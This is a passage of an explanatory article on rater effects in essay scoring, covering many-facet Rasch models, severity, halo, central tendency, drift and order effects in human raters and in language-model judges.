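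In practice, nobody knows the abilities or severities beforehand, so software estimates them together by finding the values that best account for all the scores. This works only if shared essays link every rater to every other, directly or through other raters. If Anna had scored essays from only one school and Ben from only another, no calculation could tell a strict rater from a weak school. On the German exam, two raters scored each essay, and an additional rater rescored two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles to complete the links.

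The exam's raters had extensive training, but their severities still spread over 4.64 logits, nearly a third of the spread in ability among the 307 candidates. For any given essay and criterion, the odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring levels were about 100 times greater with the most lenient rater than with the most severe. The model can also estimate the score each candidate would have received from a rater of average severity. This correction raised one candidate's average from 4.33 to 4.84, enough to move the candidate from the second-highest level to the highest.

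The Council of Europe chapter also shows that agreement between two raters can be misleading. One pair gave the same level to 12 of 20 essays, one of the best rates of agreement on the exam, but they were the two most severe of the 18 raters. When one of them was paired with a lenient colleague, the two agreed on only 5 of 21 essays, and the colleague gave the higher level on the other 16. An exam board that replaced raters because they disagreed might have kept the first pair and dismissed someone from the second.

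### How halo and central tendency show up

The equation has a term for severity but none for halo or central tendency, so researchers look for those two effects in the residuals, the differences between the scores a rater gave and the model's expected scores.

In the example above, the rater of severity 0 should give the writer about 1.50 on average. A score of 0 would leave a residual of −1.50. The software divides this by the standard deviation the model predicts for such a score, here 0.64, and gets about −2.3. Values beyond 2 in either direction should be rare, so this score would be worth checking.

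Squaring these standardized residuals and averaging them over all of a rater's scores gives a fit statistic with an expected value of 1. A value well above 1 indicates erratic scoring, while one well below 1 indicates less random variation than the model expects. Halo and central tendency can both produce low values, since both make scores too uniform, but so can two raters who secretly compare notes. Researchers also disagree about how low is too low (0.5, 0.7 and 0.75 are common limits), so the statistic can only help in choosing whose scores to examine.

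The pattern of the residuals gives better clues. If pupils generally find organization harder than content, the model predicts lower scores for organization. A rater with a strong halo effect gives the two equal scores anyway, so their residuals tend to be positive on organization and negative on content. A rater with central tendency gives the best essays lower scores than the model predicts and the weakest essays higher ones.

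Central tendency also changes the thresholds, if the model estimates a separate set for each rater. In the example, moving the two thresholds from −0.5 and 0.5 to −2 and 2 raises the probability of the middle score from 0.35 to 0.71, because the rater now needs much stronger evidence to give a high or low score.

In *Examining Rater Errors in the Assessment of Written Composition* (1994), George Engelhard used the Rasch model to look for all of these effects in Georgia's 1990 Eighth Grade Writing Test. The study used a random sample of 264 compositions, scored by 15 raters and by a committee that provided a standard for comparison. The raters differed significantly in severity. Two showed signs of halo and seemed to score each essay as a whole, although the form had separate criteria. About 80% of scores were in the two middle categories, which Engelhard took as evidence of central tendency.

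The last of these findings is the least secure, because counting how often raters used the middle categories can't distinguish cautious raters from average pupils. If most eighth-graders in Georgia wrote at a middling standard, even accurate raters would have used those categories most of the time. The model also can't detect a habit that every rater shares, because it measures each rater's severity against the group's average. If all the raters are too strict by the same amount, their severities look normal. Detecting this requires outside evidence, such as scores from an expert committee.

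### Severity that drifts

A correction for severity is simplest if each rater stays equally strict throughout. Congdon and McQueen tested whether raters do in *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (2000). Sixteen raters scored writing by 8,285 primary-school pupils over seven days, with two raters for each piece. At the end, raters scored the first day's work again so that the two sets of scores could be compared.

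Ten of the 16 raters were significantly stricter or more lenient on the last day than on the first. Their severity on individual days also differed from their average for the whole period. An exam board that used each rater's average severity to correct every score would therefore correct too much on some days and too little on others.

Raters' severity also changes over longer periods. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed a large group of raters on a national English exam between 2002 and 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency changed enough that it was difficult, though not impossible, to predict them from one round of the exam to the next.

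The effect on a whole testing programme may still be small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that scoring in mathematics stayed fairly stable, while raters of short answers in English became slightly stricter. Essay raters became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these changes moved pupils' final scores by less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide.

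This result comes from a testing company, which has an interest in showing that scoring is stable, but it does not contradict the earlier studies. When one rater grows stricter and another more lenient, the programme's average barely changes. A stable average helps a state compare its results from year to year, but a pupil can still get a lower score because the essay went to a strict rater on a day when that rater was stricter than usual.

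### Why halo is hard to prove

Carla's identical scores look suspicious partly because Anna and Ben saw differences. If they hadn't, her scores could have been accurate, because pupils who organize their essays well often have a good command of grammar too. Researchers call this real connection between the criteria true halo, and the rater's bias illusory halo. Eckes and Jin (2022) point out in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* that separating the two is the main difficulty in detecting halo. Saal and colleagues had already warned that an accurate rater can look biased when the person being rated is uniformly good or bad at a job.

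Halo can be present even when raters' scores for two skills correlate less strongly than the skills themselves, because random error lowers the observed correlation. Suppose two skills truly correlate at 0.8, and a rater scores each with a reliability of 0.5. If the errors are independent, the scores will correlate at only 0.4. If halo then raises that figure to 0.6, the bias is large, but the observed correlation is still lower than the true one. Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe (1990), in *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings*, note that several studies had found true correlations above the observed ones, a result known as "negative halo error".

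The correlations may also be weak evidence about the people being rated. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, raters watched sets of videotaped performances that differed widely in how strongly the rated qualities were actually correlated. Only extreme differences between the sets produced reliable differences in the raters' correlations. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) proposed a moratorium on using halo statistics as outcomes in applied research, because nobody could tell how much of the measured halo was error.

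Better evidence comes from giving each criterion to a different rater, as researchers did with the Western Australian writing test. Any remaining correlation between the scores must come from the essays, overlap in the rubric (the main cause in Western Australia), or something else that sways both raters, such as handwriting. If the correlation is higher when one rater gives both scores, the difference is probably illusory halo.

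*Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*, by Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, used this design with six groups of raters, all scoring responses to the same expository writing task. Four groups each gave a single analytic score, one group gave several, and one gave a holistic score. They found evidence of illusory halo in the group that gave several scores. But they could distinguish at most two qualities in the analytic scores, so some of the similarity did not come from one rater's bias.

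Saal and colleagues cite a 1949 study in which the correlation between ratings of two traits seemed to depend on how far apart the traits were on the rating form. Moving a criterion down the form cannot change a person's abilities, so such an effect has to come from the rater or the form.

More recent work tries to separate the two kinds of halo statistically. In *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects*, Jin and Chiu (2022) extended the Rasch model to do this. *Does Rating Time Predict Illusory Halo?* (2026) adds the time raters spent on each response, as recorded by scoring software. Rating time is appealing evidence because it doesn't depend on the scores, although a quick decision can also mean that an essay was easy to judge.

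### What the model takes for granted

Halo violates one of the strong assumptions behind the many-facet Rasch model. Peh and colleagues explain that models of this family assume a person's results on different items are independent once the person's ability is fixed. Carla's three scores for an essay are one judgment recorded three times, but the model counts them as three pieces of evidence, so its estimates look more precise than they are.

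The standard version also assumes that all raters are equally consistent, that every criterion separates strong from weak writers equally well, and that each rater is equally strict with every writer. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, consider these assumptions unrealistic in many settings. Their model lets a rater's severity vary from person to person and depend on the person rated just before. It also lets a rater's ability to tell good work from bad change with practice or fatigue.

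Others think it is a mistake to keep adjusting the model until it fits. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, defend the stricter Rasch tradition, which treats poor fit as a finding about the raters, the items or the construct. The simple equation allows a writer's measure to be independent of which raters scored the essay, and each added term weakens that guarantee.

The choice of model depends on how the results will be used. An exam board that is checking its raters can use the simple model and treat every misfit as a reason to investigate. If it plans to change pupils' marks, ignoring drift like that found by Congdon and McQueen could introduce new errors. A more flexible model might avoid them, but it needs more data because it has more parameters to estimate. Mignemi and colleagues caution that a small panel of around five raters reveals little about how raters in general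 differ.

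## The same rater effects in language-model judges

Rater effects are easier to study in language models than in people, because a researcher can have every judge score every essay several times for a few hundred dollars. Sunkavalli (2026) did this with 12 models and 2,377 essays in *LLM Judges as Raters*, looking for the effects that psychologists had found in people.

Of these essays, 977 were practice essays in Portuguese for the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The ENEM scores each of five competencies from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, for a total of up to 1,000. The other 1,400 were English essays from four sets in ASAP, a public 2012 collection in which two trained people scored each essay. The judges were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5 and 4.6, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5; Amazon's Nova Lite, Nova 2 Lite and Nova Pro; Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick; and Qwen3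 32B. Each judge scored every essay three times, except that Sonnet 4 scored only the Portuguese essays because it became unavailable before the English round.

Sunkavalli set the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the data, and several hypotheses failed. All 12 judges are older than the leading models of December 2026, but other researchers have since tested newer models for some of the same effects.

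### Severity

On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human scores on average, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below them. The two judges were therefore 219 points apart on the same essays. That is about 44 points per competency, more than a full step on the scale. Yet all 12 judges' correlations with the human scores lay between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who compared judges by correlation would have found them almost interchangeable. Six of them are shown here:

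| Judge | Portuguese: average gap to human scores (points of 1,000) | Portuguese: correlation with human scores | English: average gap (% of score range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | −19 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | −12 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | −22 |
| Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | −31 |
| Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | −18 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | −18 |

On the English essays, all 11 remaining judges were stricter than the human raters on every set. The gap between the strictest and the most lenient judge was 15% to 33% of the score range, depending on the set, while the two human raters differed by about 1%. This comparison is unfair to the judges because there were 11 of them and only two humans, and the gap between a group's extremes tends to grow with its size.

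The standard deviation is a fairer measure because it doesn't grow with the size of the group in this way. For two numbers, it equals their difference divided by √2. The human raters' averages on the first set differed by 0.7% of the range, so their standard deviation was about 0.5%. The judges' averages had a standard deviation of about 7.7%, roughly 15 times as large. On the other three sets, the ratio was between 8 and 11.

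Two human raters are still too few for a firm comparison. The 18 trained raters on the German exam in the previous section differed widely in severity, so other human raters might have scored more like the judges.

The table also shows that a judge's severity depends on the task. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge in Portuguese but a strict one in English. Rewording a rubric can also change which judges are stricter. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, about 94% of pairs of judges kept their order of severity in Portuguese, but only 78% did in English. A measurement of severity therefore applies only to one judge using one rubric on one kind of essay.

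Newer models are also often stricter than human raters, but some are more lenient, so a developer can't assume that an AI judge will be strict. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0 on its scale of 1 to 6. Twelve of the 18 were stricter than the human raters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b averaged 0.49 points below the human scores and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 0.28 above them, while the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash matched them almost exactly. In the tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all gave lower scores than the human raters on six of the seven datasets with graded levels.

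### When one severity figure is not enough

A judge can also be strict on one criterion and lenient on another. Sachdeva and Boudol tested this with social media comments that people had rated on ten questions, ranging from whether the comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Severity here means reluctance to attribute hateful features to a comment. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were all less severe than the median human rater, and so flagged comments more readily. The odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times as high with Llama 3.3 70B as with GPT-5.4. Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less.

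The models erred in opposite directions on different questions, which the average does not show. Relative to their own general severity, they were too ready to call a comment hate speech and mostly too reluctant to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. About 88% of both humans and models agreed that one comment about disabled people was violent, but 75% of the humans also thought it called for genocide, compared with 11% of the models. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read such questions more literally. If so, the models may have been more accurate than the humans on this comment, and a difference between a judge and human raters is not always the judge's mistake.

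Severity also varied with the target of the comment. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted, while comments about gay people generally had to be worse before a model flagged them. A single correction for severity would not remove these differences.

The models also had trouble with the answer scales. On the most extreme questions, the Rasch thresholds between answers were often in the wrong order. If the threshold for "strongly agree" is lower than the one for "agree", then "agree" is not the most likely answer for any comment. The models nonetheless agreed well with one another on the violence question, so an agreement statistic would not have revealed the problem. People had trouble with the scales too, and the dataset's creators had already merged levels on several questions to make the scale work for them.

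### New versions, new standards

Developers replace their models every few months, and software that calls a judge by name may switch to the new version with little change on the user's side. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays:

| Change of model | Change in average score (points of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
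| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would have seen a fall of 133 points even if both groups wrote equally well. All the judges ran on one hosting platform, so some of the change could come from the platform's software rather than the models.

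Sunkavalli had predicted that such changes would shift severity without affecting agreement with human scores, but quadratic weighted kappa clearly moved in four of the five cases. A fall in kappa can therefore be a sign that the judge's standard has changed, though it doesn't show whether the judge has become stricter or more lenient.

Recent models show larger shifts between versions. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, before the conference decided on them. The models, which included GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, rated papers from 1 to 4, where 3 and 4 favour acceptance. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 62% and Opus 5.5 only 10%. Opus 5.5 favoured rejecting 95 papers that Opus 4.6 favoured accepting, and the reverse never happened. On 60 papers,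 the share favoured for acceptance fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. About 24% of the conference's human reviews favoured acceptance, so by that standard the older versions were too generous and the newer ones too strict.

The two Opus versions still ranked papers similarly. On a separate group of 57 papers, the percentiles they assigned correlated at 0.73. Telling the models to give the top 30% of submissions a 3 or 4 did not make their standards match. With that instruction, Opus 4.6 favoured 92% of a smaller sample and Opus 5.5 favoured 12%.

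To find the source of the shift, Guo removed the scores from the reviews and had each Opus version rate both its own critiques and the other's. Averaged over both scorers, critiques by Opus 5.5 led to favourable ratings 35 percentage points less often than critiques by Opus 4.6. Most of this difference (24 percentage points) remained when a third model scored rewritten critiques that kept the technical points but left out evaluative wording. After the rewrite, a typical Opus 5.5 critique listed 27 weaknesses and a typical Opus 4.6 critique listed 12. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the lists against the text of 30 papers and found support for more than 80% of the points from each version. The newer model seems to be stricter partly because it finds more faults, though a human reviewer might consider many of the 27 trivial.

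A new version of a model can be stricter or more lenient than the last. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of several models score proposals for machine-learning research. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations, but Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones, so the failure was in turning its assessment into a number. Its scores didn't cluster this way when it judged computer code.

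A judge's labels can change even without a new version of the model. *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of bias in compressed language models, had a Gemini judge label the same 150 answers again a day later. Twenty-four answers lost the label "endorse" and none gained it. The likely cause was an automatic update to the program that sent requests to Gemini. The program had begun adding about 520 tokens (short pieces of text) before the researchers' prompt.

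### Asking the same judge again

Repeated calls are a natural response to an unreliable judge. Sunkavalli measured their effect with a coefficient called dependability, which shows how repeatable a judge's average over k calls would be:

dependability = variance between essays / (variance between essays + variance between calls / k)

Across the Portuguese panel, the variance between essays on the same topic was about 13,700, and the variance between calls was about 1,900. These figures give a dependability of 0.88 for one call and 0.96 for the average of three. Nine of the 12 judges reached 0.80 with one call, and the other three needed two. Much of the variation between calls came from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature of zero, one judge returned identical scores every time.

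Repetition doesn't remove severity, however, so a judge that is 189 points too strict stays that way. On three of the four English sets, even the best judge's typical error was larger than the difference between the two human raters. On one of these sets, the judge's error was 3.54 points, while the human raters differed by 1.88. The exception was a set of long narrative essays, on which Qwen3 32B's error was slightly smaller than the difference between the human raters (2.63 against 2.74).

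Different models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of combining them. Rao and Callison-Burch compared their three language models and a classifier on essays by English learners. The four agreed with one another more (an average kappa of 0.38) than with the human scores (0.18). Rangel and Davalos found that the median score of their three best models reached a kappa of 0.594 with human raters, no better than the 0.604 that the best model, GLM-5.2, reached alone.

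### Halo

Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between each judge's residuals on different criteria, using residuals from a many-facet Rasch model. On the Portuguese essays, the correlation averaged 0.26 across the 12 judges. Human raters of two English essay sets with separate trait scores showed almost no halo on one set and 0.26 on the other, or about 0.15 overall. The AI judges' average exceeded the human figure by just enough to pass a test specified in advance, which seemed to show that AI judges have more halo than trained human raters.

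But the judges and the human raters had scored different essays, in different languages and on different criteria. After an independent reviewer raised this problem, Sunkavalli had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters. The result reversed, with the median judge showing less halo than the humans on both sets of essays. On one set, the median judge had a halo of 0.19 and the two humans had 0.36 and 0.47. On the other, the median judge had 0.37 and the humans had 0.53 and 0.59.

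The human raters' figures had also risen sharply, although their scores were the same as before. In the second analysis, one Rasch model covered both the judges and the humans. The judges far outnumbered the humans, so the model's estimate of each essay's quality probably followed the judges' scores. If a human rater thought more highly of an essay than the judges did, that rater's scores would be above expectation on every trait, and the statistic would count this as halo. The second comparison is better than the first because everyone scored the same essays, but it may exaggerate human halo. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and notes that the check might never have happened if the first result had gone the other way.

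There is clearer evidence that scoring each criterion separately reduces halo. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges rescore 125 Portuguese essays, with a separate call for each competency. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Researchers also found less halo among human raters when each scored only one criterion. Separate calls keep the model from seeing its other scores, but it reads the whole essay each time, so a general impression can still affect every score.

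Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, tested whether models assess different things when each criterion gets a separate call. They had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 rate news summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, one at a time, and identified internal features that were more active on summaries that experts had rated well or badly. Features selected for the same criterion from two different halves of the summaries overlapped by 86% for Gemma and 83% for Qwen. Features selected for different criteria overlapped by only 62% and 40%, so the models were doing more than forming one general impression.

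Haldar and colleagues trained simple statistical models to predict the experts' ratings from these features. In seven of eight cases, the predictions agreed with the experts better than the judge's own scores did. On fluency, both judges' scores agreed with the experts less than expected by chance, while the predictions agreed fairly well. As with Mistral Small 3.2, some of the error seems to arise when a judge turns its assessment into a score. The comparison favours the predictions because only the statistical models were trained on expert ratings, but giving the judges' scores the same kind of training did not close the gap.

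### Can a judge describe a writer's strengths and weaknesses?

Halo matters most when the scores are meant to tell a writer what to work on. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) shows that the usual correlations with human scores reveal little about halo. The study used 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners, which trained raters had scored overall and on ten aspects such as complexity, logicality and willingness to communicate. The researchers combined the scores of the 12 most consistent raters into reference scores. GPT-4.1's complexity scores correlated with the reference scores for complexity at 0.85. But when the researchers asked it for an overall score instead, that score correlated with the same reference scores at 0.93. For willingness to communicate, the correlation was 0.34 with GPT-4.1's scores for that aspect and 0.91 with its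 overall scores.

A judge that measures only general quality can thus appear to measure ten aspects well, because the human reference scores for the aspects correlate almost perfectly with the overall reference score (0.99 for complexity and 0.98 for willingness). The human raters had to give their overall score before scoring the aspects, which could easily have produced a halo effect in the reference scores themselves.

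Bannò and colleagues therefore compared each learner's aspects with one another. They put all the scores on a common scale by subtracting the average for each aspect and dividing by its standard deviation, and then calculated:

gap = learner's average over the ten aspects − learner's score on one aspect

Suppose a learner is 1 standard deviation above the other learners on average but only 0.2 above them on logicality. Logicality counts as a relative weakness if this gap of 0.8 is at least one standard deviation of the logicality gaps across all essays. A gap at least that large in the other direction counts as a relative strength.

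Three models and a single human rater were scored on how well they found these strengths and weaknesses. The measure, F0.5, combines the share of flagged aspects that are correct with the share of real cases found, and gives more weight to the first. Flagging everything would score about 12 out of 100.

| Rater | Finding relative weaknesses | Finding relative strengths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.7 | 32.0 |
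| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.9 | 35.6 |
| One human rater | 31.4 | 34.6 |

Bannò and colleagues conclude that language models tend to be better at finding weaknesses and people at finding strengths. The averages support this only loosely. Only GPT-4.1 beat the human rater on weaknesses, and Llama 3.1 70B beat the human rater on strengths. The human rater also had a small advantage because that person's scores were part of the reference. More notably, all the scores are low. Averaging two human raters was enough to beat every model in the study, though all three models are now well behind the best available.

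### Compression towards the middle

On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. This looks like central tendency, but a judge without that tendency could produce the same pattern.

The reason is regression to the mean. Essays with very high human scores tend to be good, but the rater's random error is also more likely to have raised their scores than lowered them. Suppose human scores average 600 and have a reliability of 0.5. Essays that received 800 then deserve about 700 on average, because only half of their 200-point lead reflects higher quality. A perfect judge would give them about 700 on average and appear 100 points too strict. The same judge would give about 500 on average to essays that received 400 and appear 100 points too lenient.

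The English essays allowed a better test because each had two human scores. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first rater's score and compared the judges with the second rater, whose errors did not affect the grouping. If the judges still gave relatively low scores to the essays in the top groups, luck in the first rater's scores could not explain it.

All 11 judges still showed compression on two of the four sets. It was absent on a third set. It reversed on the fourth, the long narrative essays, where the typical judge exaggerated the differences between weak and strong writing. Compression is therefore real on some tasks, but the Portuguese figures probably overstate it.

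Rangel and Davalos found compression in all 18 of their open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the six-point scale, 97% of the models' scores were a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. The models gave an average of 4.0 to essays that people had scored 6. Regression to the mean affects that average, but it can't easily explain the models' narrow overall spread. The typical model's scores had a standard deviation only 0.62 times that of the human scores. If the human scores have a reliability of about 0.75, roughly the level of agreement between human raters on this dataset, removing all their random error would reduce their standard deviation only to about 0.87 times its original value (the square root of 0.75).

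Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 agreed with the human scores much more closely than most of these models did. Their kappas of 0.75 and 0.73 were close to the agreement between human raters. They scored only 50 essays, so the estimates are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.59 to 0.85 for Fable 5.1.

Guo's conference reviews show that the newest models can still bunch their scores. The 20 models gave one of the two middle ratings, 2 or 3, in 473 of 475 reviews, while human reviewers did so in 60 of 72. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 1 or 2 to 16 of 20 papers that had won awards at leading conferences. A finer scale recovered some of the lost information. On papers with known decisions, the ratings from GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones no better than chance. When the same models estimated each paper's percentile among all submissions, they ranked an accepted paper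 above a rejected one 66% and 72% of the time, respectively.

### Calibration and its limits

The simplest remedy for severity is to have people score a sample of essays, calculate how far the judge's scores fall below theirs on average, and add that amount to every score the judge gives. Sunkavalli tested this on essays outside the sample. The judges' typical error on the Portuguese essays was 191 points before calibration. It fell to 167 with ten human-scored essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Stretching the scale as well as shifting it reduced the error to 154. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of scores did worse, with an error of 178, because it fitted the peculiarities of the small sample.

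Errors near a pass mark have more serious consequences. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on the human scores but failed on those of Amazon's Nova Lite. Calibration on 100 essays, which added the same amount to every score, cut this to 10%. But it also raised weak essays above the pass mark, and wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%. After calibration, 26% of essays were still on the wrong side of the pass mark, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges is fit to make such decisions alone.

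That 26% depends on human scores of uncertain quality. The Portuguese scores come from websites where pupils submit practice essays for correction. Each essay has one set of scores, with no record of who gave them or whether a second person would have agreed. Any mistake in the human score counts as the judge's error, so the true rate of wrong decisions could be lower. Such mistakes also lower all the correlations with human scores and make it hard to say how strict a judge is in absolute terms. They don't affect the 219-point gap between the strictest and the most lenient judge, which comes from comparing the judges with each other.

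The English essays provide a firmer check on the uncalibrated judges. Sunkavalli used the second human rater's scores on one set as the standard and set the pass mark at 4 out of 6. The judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays, with a median of 66%, while the first human rater wrongly failed 4%.

A fixed correction works poorly if a judge's severity depends on the quality of the work. In Zhang and Yang's tests, Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment could make the two versions match. Calibration can even reduce agreement with human scores when the judge gives only whole numbers. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to learn where each level should begin on a model's scale. This lowered the best model's kappa from 0.604 to 0.538, because a judge that rarely gives scores other than 2, 3 and 4 leaves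 few places to set the boundaries. Averaging the three best models' scores produced finer values, and calibrating those averages raised kappa to 0.621.

Each new version needs its own calibration, so users have to notice when the judge has changed. Sunkavalli's method is to keep a fixed set of essays, score them with the old and new versions, and test whether the average difference is zero. Across the five version changes, the differences for single essays had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points. With 20 essays, the average difference has a standard error of about 10 to 23 points, so a shift of 133 points is easy to detect. A 20-essay test would catch four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change in Opus would take about 100 essays.

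An average can still hide the worst failures, as it did with the Mistral judge. Zhang and Yang therefore recommend scoring a few dozen sample items and checking three things in order. If most items get the same score, the new judge is unusable for that task. If the scores vary but the ranking has changed by more than it does between two runs of the same version, users should either rescore earlier work or keep the old judge. Calibration is enough only if the ranking holds and just the overall score level has shifted.

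## How order and surrounding work change a score

Severity, halo and central tendency are habits that a rater brings to every essay, but an essay's score can also depend on the order in which the essays are marked. The same rater may give an essay different marks depending on whether it follows a run of excellent essays or a run of poor ones.

This happens in two opposite ways. In a contrast effect, good essays make the next one look worse and lower its score. In assimilation, they raise its score, because the rater marks the new essay more like the ones before it. A simple formula covers both:

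score = deserved score + b × (average of the preceding essays − deserved score)

A negative b means contrast and a positive b means assimilation. Suppose an essay deserves a 4 out of 6:

| What the rater read before | Contrast (b = −0.25) | Assimilation (b = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Three essays that deserve a 6 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Three essays that deserve a 2 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

When essays are shuffled, the errors caused by reading order largely cancel out in the exam's average, but they remain in each pupil's score. A second rater helps most when they read the essays in a different order. Raters who read in the same order tend to make the same errors, which inflates their agreement.

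### Contrast in experiments

Early studies found a contrast effect. In Hales and Tokar (1975), college students scored the same mediocre essays significantly higher after poor essays than after good ones. Hughes, Keeling and Tuck (1980, 1983) reached similar conclusions with essays of moderate quality, and Daly and Dickson-Markman (1982) also found contrast. Zhao and colleagues (2017) review these experiments in *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* and point out that most of the raters were inexperienced and untrained and scored only a few essays.

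Hughes and Keeling gave raters model essays as a fixed standard in 1984, but the contrast effect persisted, according to a bibliography entry quoted by the blogger RayS (2011) in *Research*. Experienced professionals can show the effect too. In *Relatively speaking*, Yeates, Cardell and colleagues randomly assigned 61 clinicians to three groups to score a series of performances, and found contrast effects in both their scores and their written feedback.

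Kravitz and Balzer (1992), in *Context effects in performance appraisal*, argue that the standard design for such experiments has flaws that make its results ambiguous. In their own study, 123 undergraduates rated an average lecture after watching two good lectures, two poor ones or none. If a mediocre essay scores higher after poor essays than after good ones, the poor essays may have raised its score, the good ones may have lowered it, or both. Researchers can tell which only by including a group that, like the third one here, sees no other work first.

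### Assimilation in real exams

Studies of working essay raters have found the opposite effect. Attali (2011) found that professional raters on a large standardized test tended to score each essay close to the scores they had just given. The effect was weaker when more time passed between scores.

Zhao and colleagues studied an English exam that counted towards college admission in one Chinese province. Candidates wrote at least 60 words about an event shown in a series of pictures, for up to 20 points. Over five days, 88 raters gave 146,727 scores to about 67,500 essays, which a computer distributed at random.

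For each score, the researchers counted how many of the same rater's previous nine scores were high (16 or more). They adjusted for the candidate's results on other parts of the exam and for differences between raters. An essay that followed nine high scores would be expected to score about 1.8 points more than one that followed none, but such runs are rare. In a more typical comparison, an essay that followed four high scores would be expected to score about 0.6 points more than one that followed a single high score, a difference of 13% of a standard deviation.

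The estimated effect of nine high scores also varied between raters, from almost nothing to 4.5 points, and seven of the 88 raters showed no clear effect. Assimilation was weaker among raters who had worked on more exams of this kind and among those whose scores seldom needed a third rater to settle a disagreement.

Zhao and colleagues, like Attali, think working conditions explain why these results differ from the early experiments. Their raters averaged about 330 scores a day on very similar essays. Work at that pace becomes partly automatic, and a tired rater has little energy to compare essays. In the early experiments, researchers had deliberately chosen essays that differed sharply, which made raters more likely to compare them.

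This can't be the whole explanation, because the clinicians in the study by Yeates and colleagues were professionals and still showed contrast. Ramineni (2008) also found contrast in the scoring of the United States medical licensing exam, using a method similar to Zhao and colleagues'.

Another difference is that the experiments varied the quality of the preceding essays, while the exam studies used the scores the rater had given them. Those scores also reflect the rater's mood. If a rater is generous for an hour, every score in that hour goes up, and high scores follow high scores even if no essay affects the score of the next. This is a short-term version of the drift in severity that Congdon and McQueen found, but it looks like assimilation.

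Zhao and colleagues report that they could treat neighbouring errors in their model as independent. This is evidence against drift, but true assimilation should also have made those errors related. A cleaner test would measure the quality of the preceding essays by other raters' scores, which don't depend on the mood of the rater being studied.

Scores can also rise over time, regardless of the quality of the preceding work. *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?* reports that judges in a television dance competition gave higher ratings over 20 seasons, and that professors gave higher grades when they taught the same course again. The dancers and the teaching may have improved, but ratings also rose in an experiment where people rated short stories in random order over two weeks.

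### The order of criteria on the rubric

In an eye-tracking study by Winke and Lim (2015), raters used a rubric with the criteria side by side in columns. They paid most attention to the leftmost column, content, and least to the rightmost, mechanics. But that may be because they thought content was more important.

*The Effects of Primacy on Rater Cognition* (Ballard, 2017), a Michigan State University dissertation, used two versions of one rubric to separate the effect of a column's position from the effect of its subject matter. The second version had the same columns in reverse order. Thirty-one novice raters trained on one version and scored 20 essays. Five weeks later, they trained on the other version and scored the same essays again.

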